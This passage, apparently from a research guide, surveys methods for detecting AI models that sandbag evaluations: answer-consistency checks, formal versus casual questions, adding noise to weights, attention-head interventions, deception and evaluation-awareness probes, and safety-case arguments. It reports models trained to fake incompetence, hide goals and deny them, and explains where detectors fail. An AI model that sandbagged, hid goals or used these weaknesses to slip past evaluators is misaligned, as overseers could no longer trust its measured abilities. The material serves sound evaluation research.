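Changing the settings can also cause contradictions. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* describes a test of four models on 120 pairs of related questions under six configurations. The models' answers contradicted each other about twice as often when the configuration changed between the two questions as when it stayed the same. Having models reason in writing reduced contradictions on deductive questions but increased them on questions about the most likely explanation. An evaluator should therefore keep the settings fixed when changing the wording. Asking each wording several times would also help show how much the answers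 vary when nothing changes.

The assumption that fakers improvise is also doubtful. Even if a capable model looks for a believable wrong answer afresh each time, it may keep choosing the most tempting one, which for the planets question is probably Mercury. A model like Cedar, which Taylor and colleagues trained to imitate a weaker model, has even less need to improvise. If it imitates the weaker model well, its answers will vary about as much as that model's do.

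Some models faking incompetence do seem to improvise their answers. The small Llama model that favoured the letter E usually switched to a different option when the options moved to new letters. But nobody reported how often it switches when answering honestly, so faking may not explain all of the switching.

### How often the check is right

Lin and colleagues tested C³ on models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag. Some setups used direct instructions and others were more natural. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, C³ could detect sandbagging where other black-box methods failed.

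*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that C³ caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-positive rate. It concludes that there is a real signal to detect but that "the problem remains open".

As with person-fit, what a result means depends on how likely sandbagging was to begin with:

| Chance of sandbagging before the check | After a flag | After a pass |
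|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 26% |
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 1% | 12% | 0.3% |

A flag is strong evidence of sandbagging if the evaluator already had good reason to suspect it, but a pass is less informative. An evaluator who put the chance of sandbagging at one in two before the test would still have to put it at about one in four after a pass.

These figures also depend on the suspect model resembling the sandbaggers that Lin and colleagues tested. A faker that always gave the same wrong answer would pass more often, so a pass would be weaker evidence that the model isn't faking. In November 2026, Soopal and colleagues called C³ the strongest current black-box detector, but they had not tested it against a faker that adapts to it.

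### A lie detector that recognised the author

The companion paper is mainly about a different detector, which failed in a way that could mislead evaluators. To build this kind of detector, researchers collect honest and deceptive texts, convert them into embeddings, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Lin and colleagues were the first to try this on sandbagging. Their detector caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test included texts from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. Flagging one text in twenty at random would have caught about 5%.

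The detector had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. If most of the honest examples come from model A and most of the deceptive ones from model B, a detector can score well by learning B's style, without learning anything about deception. Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem by giving such detectors only honest texts from two models. The detectors still separated the two models' texts with high accuracy.

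Models are easy to tell apart in other ways too. With a 40-question ability test, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models on at least one of their safety benchmarks. They compared ability scores, not writing style, but the result shows how easily a detector can find differences between models that have nothing to do with honesty.

An evaluator who relied on the 89% figure and used this detector on a new model could miss nearly all of the sandbagging. The detector might also flag an honest model whose style resembled that of the liars in the training data. C³ avoids that mistake because it compares a model's answers only with that model's other answers. It could still flag an honest model that is unusually erratic, which is another reason to run it on honest models of similar ability.

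Lin and colleagues found a related problem with trusted monitoring, in which a model that the evaluator trusts reads another model's answers and rates how suspicious they are. The correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66, so the monitor tended to rate answers as suspicious because they were wrong. Such ratings are nearly useless for judging whether a low score is faked, since a weak model and a faker both give many wrong answers. The blue team made a similar mistake when it accused Yew, a weak but honest model, of sandbagging.

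Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a detector compare honest and sandbagged answers from the same model and control for correctness. They also recommend running the detector on two honest models, where it should find nothing. A high detection rate means little if the detector's developers did not take these steps, so an evaluator choosing a detector can ask whether they did.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a similar failure with unfamiliar kinds of lies. Researchers got openly available models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and larger models often did better without this training.

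### Asking formally and casually

An evaluator can also test the same knowledge while changing what the question seems to be for. OpenAI did this for research work by giving Astra paired coding tasks. One researcher has tried it with biosecurity questions.

The researcher took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, and rewrote each as an open question in two forms. One was formal and sounded like part of an evaluation, and the other was casual, with the loose spelling and punctuation of someone typing into a chatbot. The researcher removed the answer options because they made leading models suspect a test even when the wording was casual.

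Three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then answered 200 questions in each form. A prompt told them to answer wrongly if a question looked like a lab's pre-release test and correctly if it looked like a real user's question. For all three models, accuracy differed by at least 50% between the two forms. Without the prompt, the difference was negligible by comparison, so the gap wasn't simply due to the casual questions being easier. GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual questions with the prompt as without it. When the researcher labelled the casual questions as part of an evaluation, accuracy fell by at least 50%.

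A gap like this is better evidence than a high C³ score because it doesn't depend on interpreting mistakes. A model that answers the casual questions correctly has the knowledge, whatever the reason it does poorly on the formal ones.

However, the experiment may overstate how well the check works, because the prompt told the models to treat test-like and natural questions differently, which is the difference the check measures. The experiment therefore shows that these models can tell the two forms apart and follow the rule. As with OpenAI's paired tasks, a model that always held back would show no gap. A password-locked model would also show no gap, unless one of the forms happened to contain the password.

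The check also fails if the model detects that the casual question is a test, because it would then underperform on both forms, and two low scores look just like real ignorance. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, and they correctly identified current safety evaluations as tests. This shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the models act on it. A model that did act on it could detect a carelessly disguised test. Two hundred chatty questions about dangerous biology would look odd if they all arrived in one conversation, and a model might recognise the content of a public test even if the spelling were worse.

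Even a real gap can have an innocent cause, because two wordings may differ in more than their apparent purpose. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* reports this problem in a study of whether models give worse answers to users who seem malicious. In an early version of one experiment, the malicious user wanted material for a racist tweet and the other user wanted it for a professional report. The model might have given the first user less detail because a tweet needs less, so the prompts were rewritten. A casual biology question could likewise invite a shorter answer, which a grader might then score lower.

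Their main experiment used 494 medical questions, each in two versions that asked for the same advice. In one pair, a woman says she noticed her husband's slurred speech while sorting receipts. The receipts are for a charity drive in one version, and in the other they are fakes that cover up her theft from the charity. Even after the researchers removed refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics, models gave the malicious users less advice, though that advice was no worse. The effect was small and not always consistent. This suggests that a model may hold back a little without being told to, and that a test that marks answers only as right or wrong would miss such a difference.

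The researchers also changed multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to imply that the user was a terrorist or criminal. Scores did not generally drop. Two Llama models seemed to do worse, but only because they more often put their answers in the wrong format. The difference disappeared among correctly formatted answers.

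## Adding noise to the model's weights

An evaluator who can change a model's weights can make small random changes to them and see how the model's score changes. Some researchers call this "fuzzing", or getting the model drunk. Tice and colleagues proposed the check in 2024 and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They reasoned that the changes should make an honest model worse, because it is already performing as well as it can. A model faking incompetence can do the task but has a habit of failing at it. If the changes disrupt that habit before they disrupt the ability, its score will go up.

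### How the check works

An evaluator could run the check like this:

1. Run the test several times on the unaltered model and average the scores.
2. For each weight, draw a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, multiply it by a noise level, σ, and add the result to the weight.
3. Run the test again on the altered model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random numbers and with several values of σ, from barely noticeable to destructive.
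5. Calculate the improvement ratio.

The improvement ratio is:

best accuracy in any run with noise / average accuracy without noise

If a model averages 30% without noise and reaches 45% in its best noisy run, the ratio is 1.5. The evaluator doesn't need to understand the weights or have examples of the model sandbagging.

Tice and colleagues prompted or trained models of various sizes to underperform on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and hazardous subjects. Adding noise to the weights tended to lower the scores of honest models and often raised those of sandbagging ones. In one setting, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, underperformed without being instructed to, and noise restored its full performance.

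Results on password-locked models were weaker. The online post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that the original method only partly unlocked them. It also reports that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" in an attempt to use it while retraining such a model.

### Cedar and Oak under noise

The blue team did not try noise during the auditing game, but Taylor and colleagues tested it afterwards, once they knew which models were sandbagging. They added the noise through small add-on matrices instead of changing every weight separately, and confirmed that this method reproduced the original results on models prompted to fail. For those models, the improvement ratio was typically about 2.

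For Cedar and Oak, which had learned to underperform through training, the ratio averaged 1.094 on tests they sandbagged and 1.038 on tests they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076 respectively. If both sets of ratios followed a bell curve, the ratio would separate sandbagged tests from honest ones with an AUC of only about 0.66, so an evaluator would learn very little from a ratio of 1.09 on a new model.

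Cedar's 1.25 on the reasoning questions looks more impressive, but noise also raised its score, though often by slightly less, after the researchers had entered the password and it was no longer holding back. Oak's clearest rise was in noughts and crosses. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a success in their appendix, where they count the game among the tests on which Oak held back, but elsewhere they say it held back only on hacking puzzles. If the second statement is right, one of the method's most striking results was a false alarm.

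### Why the best of many runs misleads

The improvement ratio compares the best noisy run with an average, so luck alone can push it above 1.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and noise has no effect on it. An evaluator makes ten noisy runs, each on 100 fresh questions. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores will be 57.7% on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The expected ratio is therefore about 1.15, even though the model has no hidden ability. The table shows how this ratio changes with the size of the test, the number of runs and the model's accuracy.

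| True accuracy | Noisy runs | Questions per run | Expected best score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 57.7% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 10 | 100 | 26.2% | 1.31 |

A more thorough search makes the problem worse, because each extra run is another opportunity to get a high score by chance. The last row is the most worrying for evaluators, because chance inflates the ratio most when the original score is low, and low scores are the ones they need to check. This inflation could also explain some of the gap between 1.094 and 1.038, because Cedar and Oak scored lower on the tests where they were sandbagging.

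Using the same questions in every run reduces the problem, since no run can get an easier set. A better solution is to choose the best altered model on one set of questions and then compare it with the original on a fresh set. In the example, the chosen model's score would fall back to about 50%. If each model answered 1,000 fresh questions, chance would produce a gap of more than 4.4 percentage points only about one time in 20.

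### Honest models that improve

Fresh questions can show that a rise in score is real, but not that the model was sandbagging. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that random noise can substantially improve models that nobody suspects of holding back.

Gan and Isola made thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of questions, and combined their answers to different questions by vote. One of their models was OLMo3-7B, whose developers have published its training data and methods, so Gan and Isola could rule out intentional sandbagging. On a set of maths problems, the unaltered model scored 31.3% and the group of 50 altered copies scored 59.3%. A vote among repeated answers from the unaltered model scored 36.2%, so voting can't explain most of the gain. A single altered copy generally gained much less than a group of 50, so an evaluator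 looking at one copy at a time would see a smaller effect.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that noise almost never substantially improves an honest model. Larger models may also produce more false alarms. Gan and Isola tested models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that random changes improved larger models' scores more often.

Some of the improvement came from better formatting. On school maths problems, a small Qwen model gained 19.0 percentage points because the altered copies put correct answers in the required format, and another 12.3 points because they solved problems that the original had got wrong. The first gain is a clear case of under-elicitation, since the original model had solved those problems but lost marks for formatting.

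Taylor and colleagues had the same problem. For each test, they measured how far Cedar and Oak had fallen below the public model that the red team built them from, and compared this with the improvement ratio. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was about the same whether or not the researchers had entered the password. Adding noise seems to identify tests on which a model could do better, whatever the reason for its low score.

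If noise raises a low score substantially and the rise holds up on fresh questions, the original score understates what the model can do and shouldn't be used to justify lighter safeguards. But the evaluator can't conclude from this that the model was sandbagging. Noise can also weaken refusals, as Shahani and Scheutz (2025) found in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, so an evaluator should count refusals separately.

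As with answer letters and rewording, a fair test compares the suspect model with honest models of similar size and score, using the same questions and the same number of noisy runs for each. If the honest models typically reach a ratio of 1.15, a ratio of 1.15 from the suspect model is no evidence of sandbagging.

### Access and cost

An evaluator who can only send questions to a model over the internet can't use this check. The developer could add the noise and share the results, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to do it properly.

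The check also requires many runs. Using ten noise levels with five sets of random numbers each would mean running the whole test 50 times. This is practical for short multiple-choice questions, but on a hacking task with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, one attempt with each altered model would take up to 500 million tokens.

Noise may also make long tasks harder for a model to finish. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete the task 82% of the time. If noise lowers its accuracy to 99% per step, its completion rate falls to 13%, and this loss could hide any gain from disrupting the sandbagging. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller. Taylor and colleagues were surprised that noise sometimes raised scores on hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses, though the results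 were less clear than on simple questions.

The model might also notice the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed models' activations and asked them whether anything had happened. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest noise, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. The noise was in the activations rather than the weights, and the researchers asked directly, so it isn't clear that a model would notice noise in its weights during an ordinary test. If it did, it might take the noise as a sign that it was being tested.

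### Changing selected parts of the model

Random noise changes useful parts of a model as often as harmful ones. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the parts involved in sandbagging. They looked at attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words when it processes a new one.

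The researchers gave a model the same questions twice, once telling it to answer honestly and once telling it to answer wrongly. For each pair of heads, they measured how closely their outputs varied together across the questions, and treated the strongest 25% of pairs as connected. They then sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected when the model was honest. When the model was sandbagging, connections within these groups became rarer in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect.

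Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. In two of the models, they compared this with switching off random heads, testing both on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mistral-24B scored 45.5% with the selected heads off and about 22% with random heads off. Qwen3-32B scored 61.3% and about 28%. On a general-knowledge test, switching off the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points across the four models.

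In a stronger version, they adjusted the selected heads using four correct answers as training examples. The table compares this method with adding noise, using the same hazardous-knowledge test for both. All the models were prompted to fail.

| Model | No intervention | Noise | Adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8% | 33.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 49.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 57.5% |
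| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 24.7% | 62.9% |

Niyigaba and colleagues chose the noise settings on separate questions, which makes the gains from noise more trustworthy than a simple improvement ratio. Noise helped three of the four models but did much less than adjusting the heads. That comparison is a little unfair because the noise method used no correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same four examples also did better than noise on most of these models.

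The gap was wider when the models had been trained to sandbag. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 15% to 16% with noise, compared with about 52% with adjusted heads. But evaluators might not need to change the weights in such cases, because putting five correctly answered questions in the prompt raised the two models' scores to 58% and 51%.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two "circuit-broken" models, which had been trained further so that their internal activations moved far from normal whenever the password was missing. These models scored about 0% with noise added to their weights, but 57% and 39% with adjusted heads.

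The method needs an honest condition to compare with the sandbagging one, which is a serious drawback for an evaluator who only suspects that a model is sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues got around this for the trained models by writing the first few words of each answer for them, which partly restored their performance. This may not work on a model whose sandbagging is harder to disrupt. They also measured how much ability they could recover from known sandbaggers, but did not test how often honest weak models would improve in the same way. Their results make a good case for using the method to elicit ability, but not yet for using it to detect sandbagging.

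### Why noise may work better on a prompt than on training

One hypothesis is that noise works when sandbagging is a shallow habit and fails when it is a well-learned imitation. If a model works out the right answer and then spoils it, noise might disrupt the spoiling and leave the answer. A model like Cedar may have no separate spoiling step to disrupt. A reader commenting on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* similarly suggests that deception breaks first because it is more complex than honesty, but that this difference may shrink in more capable models. On very hard tasks, the model's ability might break before the deception does.

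The fall in the improvement ratio from about 2 to 1.094 fits this hypothesis, but Cedar's high starting score explains part of the fall. Cedar scored 75% on the reasoning questions without its password and 90% with it, so recovering all of its hidden ability would have given a ratio of only 1.2. Models told to fail usually start much lower and have more room to improve.

Another experiment gives the hypothesis some support. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) compared small models' activations during sandbagging and honest answering, and found the direction in which they differed most on average. At a single layer, they moved the sandbagging model's activations along that direction to the honest position. This restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs with models that had learned to fail from a prompt, fine-tuning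 or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96%. The same intervention failed at every layer of circuit-broken models. So some sandbagging depends on one simple internal signal, but some involves changes throughout much of the model.

However, the hypothesis predicts a slightly different division. Ordinary fine-tuned password locks were as simple as prompted sandbagging, yet noise did little to improve the performance of Niyigaba and colleagues' password-locked models. A simple signal may survive random noise even if someone who knows where it is could easily change it. Those password-locked models had also learned to give wrong answers, not to copy a weaker model, so a model may be able to resist noise without being a good imitator.

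To test the hypothesis properly, researchers could train two copies of the same model to the same low score, one by teaching it to give wrong answers and the other by teaching it to imitate a weaker model. They could then add the same noise to both copies.

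## Reading the model's internal activations

Checking a model's answers can't expose faked incompetence if the answers show no sign of it, and a model that imitates a weaker one accurately may show none. An evaluator with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations, the internal values it computes while answering. If two models give the same wrong answer, one because it can't do better and the other because it is holding back, their activations might still differ. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect that difference. A probe can work even when the imitation is accurate, as long as the model's activations represent that it is being deceptive.

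### Training and scoring a probe

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token. A linear probe reads this list, h, at a chosen layer and turns it into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained such a probe to detect deception. *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the method:

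1. Give the model factual statements, some under an instruction to be honest and some under an instruction to deceive.
2. Cut the last five words from each statement and record the activations for the last five tokens that remain.
3. Choose w and b so that tokens from the deceptive condition score high and tokens from the honest one score low.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, leaving out any written reasoning.
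5. Score the model's replies to ordinary requests, and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it.

Suppose each token had only two numbers, which average (1, 3) in the honest condition and (4, 2) in the deceptive one. A simple way to choose w is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives (3, −1), and b can be 0. A typical honest token then scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0, and a typical deceptive one scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 10. If a new answer has three tokens with activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 3), they score 8, 4 and 9, and the answer's score is their average, 7. If ten out of 1,000 ordinary replies score above 6, the threshold is 6 and the probe flags the answer.

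The last step, setting the threshold, is easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate. But *Did you lie?* found that their published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens in ordinary replies, rather than each reply's average score. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

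The correction does not affect the probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Soopal and colleagues report an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 on test sets that included sandbagging. But an evaluator with a suspect model has to choose a threshold without knowing which of the model's answers are honest.

### From prompted models to trained ones

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried this kind of probe on the Llama models they had prompted to underperform. With the small model, the probe still worked well on harder questions, where the AI reader that examined the model's reasoning had struggled. On the larger model's hacking puzzles, the probe's AUC was 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the AI reader. With a threshold set on ordinary chat, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagged attempts and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones.

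The comparison gave the probe an advantage. The researchers hid the instruction to underperform from the AI reader, but the probe read the model's activations, which carry information forward from everything in the prompt. The probe may therefore have detected the instruction instead of the deception, and a model that underperforms for its own reasons has no such instruction to detect.

The researchers then trained four models to sandbag, and the probes did worse on them, though by different amounts.

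### Probes in the auditing game

In Taylor and colleagues' game, the model Cedar was a good test of whether a probe could catch convincing faking, because its transcripts had shown no sign of it. The blue team told each suspect model to play an honest or a dishonest character and trained probes on the resulting activations.

The probes worked on Cedar. On many of the tests, they gave it higher scores than they gave the honest Llama-3.1-8B, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were also higher than those of the public model it came from, and higher than its own when they entered the password. The difference remained after they accounted for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so wrong answers alone didn't explain it. Puzzlingly, in noughts and crosses, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar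 played well than when it blundered.

The probes failed on Oak, which deliberately did badly on hacking puzzles. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the researchers unlocked it. The red team had expected probes to struggle on tasks like these, because a model can fail a puzzle without saying anything false.

The blue team did know not to trust Oak's probe, because it had failed a test the team ran on every probe. The team told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as the model's accuracy fell.

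The probes also raised false alarms. Before the game, the red team had seen deception probes react to double negatives and repeated answer options, so it trained both habits into Oak and the honest model Baobab. The blue team could see that these habits were setting off the probes, but could not separate their effect from any real sign of sandbagging. Maple, another honest model, looked suspicious because the blue team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. Its score was no longer elevated when the team used a larger and more varied set.

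The blue team therefore had a correct warning about Cedar in the first phase but set it aside. This was understandable, because the same method was giving wrong results on other models and the team couldn't tell what the probes had learned. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions.

The game's rules also favored probes by barring the red team from training models against them. Other researchers have shown that such training can teach a model to evade a probe.

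After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically to detect sandbagging, using transcripts in which Llama-3.1-8B was told to underperform. These did no better overall. They gave Cedar higher sandbagging scores on hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses, but missed its sandbagging on the reasoning questions and still missed Oak.

They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that people can label. Some features active in Cedar and Oak looked suspicious, such as those related to programming errors and hedging. But in the honest public model that both came from, the most active feature was about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing in these tests. The blue team might easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging too.

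### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe learns whatever difference best separates the two sets of activations it is trained on, and that difference may not be deception. Lin and colleagues' text detector had the same problem when it learned to recognise which model wrote a text.

A probe may rely on the model's own words as a shortcut. If a model writes that it intends to fail, its activations will reflect that sentence, and a probe can do well by detecting something that anyone could read. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boxo and colleagues in which the AUC of sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on model organisms that never stated their intent. This is a serious weakness because evaluators most need probes for models that don't write down their plans.

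*The Illusion of Intent* found a similar problem in probes for malicious intent. The probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed words that gave the answer away. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts as more malicious than malicious ones.

Fine-tuning can mislead a probe too. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish a sandbagging model from the original model, and it also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

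Probes may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception. One researcher trained probes on role-played lies and tested them on sandbagging in five small models. The AUC was between 0.16 and 0.27, so the probes mostly gave honest answers higher deception scores than sandbagged ones.

The Anthropic study *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion, although its detectors were fine-tuned models and not probes. It reports that the detectors did much worse on new kinds of lies, and that sandbagging was nearly impossible to detect with detectors trained on other kinds.

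In the one exception, a detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability also worked on chess models that chose bad moves to keep their rating under a limit. Both sets of models were pretending to be unable to do something, so the detector may have learned something about faked inability, or only what such conversations look like. Hopkins and colleagues say methods based on internal representations might generalise better than their detectors did.

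The labels in such studies are also uncertain. When an AI judge rechecked the examples with full information about how the researchers produced them, it changed about a quarter of the labels. A detector trained on the original labels would have learned from many examples that weren't clearly lies.

### The sense of being tested

A model that sandbags strategically has to recognise when it is being tested, so evaluators could look for that recognition in its activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes 480 probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B, using six training sets and all 80 layers. The probe the researchers chose for further work separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. It classed 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging dataset as tests, but only 37% in a dataset of short questions that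 resembled real situations.

The probe might be reacting to the format of tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format of prompts independently of their purpose and found that such probes mostly responded to the structured layout of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts. A high score may therefore show only that a prompt is laid out like a test, so it is weak evidence that the model thinks it is being evaluated.

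If a sense of being tested causes sandbagging, suppressing it should restore the model's score. The same researchers tried this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model got 58.6% right when it tried and 15.6% when told to sandbag, and they measured how much of this gap each method closed:

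recovery = (score after steering − sandbagged score) / (true score − sandbagged score)

The last column of the table converts their results back into scores.

| Method | Recovery | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe's direction | under 5% | under 18% |
| Steering with the best sparse-autoencoder feature | 25% | about 26% |
| Ending the prompt with a note that the model was in real use | 83% | about 51% |

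The middle row is less impressive than it looks. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the best steering brought the model up to about that level. Steering may have stopped the model from avoiding right answers without bringing out what it knew. A feature for Japanese emoticons did almost as well, with a score of 25.0% (a recovery of 21.8%). Emoticons seem unlikely to help a model recall biology, but almost any disturbance might make its answers more random.

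The note in the prompt worked far better than either kind of steering and required no access to the model's activations. But this model had been instructed to sandbag, and a model with its own reasons to hold back might not believe the note.

Another researcher ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. A direction in the activations distinguished prompts framed as tests from other prompts, with an AUC of about 0.81 on new framings. But steering along this direction changed the sandbagging model's score by less than two percentage points, and the direction predicted which questions the model would sandbag no better than chance. The steering was weak, so stronger steering might have had more effect.

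### When a model fails out of habit

A deception probe can work only if the model represents that it is deceiving. Hopkins and colleagues repeat a comparison with stick insects, which fool other animals without planning to. A model trained to give weak answers may likewise do so by reflex. Taylor and colleagues warn that this could be true of their sandbaggers, which learned to imitate a weaker model without being given any reason to. Cedar's raised probe scores suggest that it represented something like deception anyway. Oak's results fit a reflex, but a badly trained probe would also have produced them.

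*Did you lie?* tried to remove this ambiguity with 13 models that stated a hidden belief or behaviour in their reasoning and denied it in their answers. Two of them failed at maths when asked in English but not in other languages. The test questions were about the models' hidden behaviour, so the probes were tested on detecting false denials of sandbagging, not sandbagged maths answers.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. For a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. A newer probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUC of 0.75, so they usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. Part of the problem was again the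 threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and didn't suit these models.

A larger set of training examples may help a lot. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. They trained probes that could combine information from several layers and many tokens, then tested the probes on seven of the institute's models and one of their own. Each model had a hidden goal and denied it.

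On five of the eight models, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. This is strong evidence that probes can find something the text doesn't show, because one model's lie could be word for word the same as another's honest denial. It is weaker evidence that a probe is needed, because a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

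The probe's results can depend heavily on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, and denied doing so, when its prompt said the user was a business customer. The probe caught 94% of these denials with a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials of having the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-plan role "believes" it has no such goal. An evaluator who examined a model only in a harmless role could therefore miss a goal that it pursues in another.

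The probe did worst on the model that sandbagged maths, with an AUC of 0.63. The researchers argue that the probe was working properly and that the model may not have believed it was a sandbagger when asked without prior context. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which is good evidence for their explanation in this case. However, researchers could give the same explanation for almost any miss, since they can rarely check independently what a model believes.

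A model that fails out of habit misleads an evaluator as much as one that fails on purpose. If a deception probe detects nothing, the evaluator still can't tell whether the model is failing out of habit or lacks the ability.

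## What a safety case can rest on a low score

An evaluator who has run all the checks still has to decide what the low score justifies. They can set out that decision in a safety case, a method AI developers have borrowed from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until it is decommissioned.

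Low scores matter most to an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument is attractive because it should hold whatever goals the model has after release, but it depends on the model having tried during the tests.

### From "it cannot" to "it was not holding back"

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans and colleagues showed how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. They identify the ways a model could contribute to an attack, choose test tasks to represent them, specify how to run the tests, and connect the results to the main claim. The table extends such an argument down to the assumption about sandbagging, with each claim depending on the ones below it.

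| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack | Any failure further down |
| Serious help would involve certain kinds of work, such as finding flaws in software | Attackers use the model in a way that nobody listed |
| A model that fails the test tasks cannot do that work | The tasks are harder than the real work, or unlike it |
| The model fails the test tasks | Bad luck or faulty grading |
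| The testers used good prompts, tools and budgets | Under-elicitation |
| The model was not holding back | Sandbagging |

A developer could defend the last claim by arguing that the model had no reason to hold back, or that its training had rewarded it for trying. If the developer relies on checks for sandbagging, the argument runs like this:

1. A model that was holding back would have left signs that the checks can find.
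2. The checks found no signs.
3. Therefore, the model was not holding back.

The first of these steps is the assumption that a model would fake incompetence clumsily enough for the checks to catch it. Without that assumption, checks that find no faking show only that the model is either honest or good at faking. The assumption is easy to leave unstated because a clean set of checks can seem like evidence by itself.

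Balesni and colleagues sketched a safety case about scheming in 2024, where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. They made a similar assumption into a separate argument: a developer could argue that its model is incapable of scheming. They also proposed arguing that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to get round them, which doesn't require the model to be incapable of anything.

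### How Anthropic makes the argument

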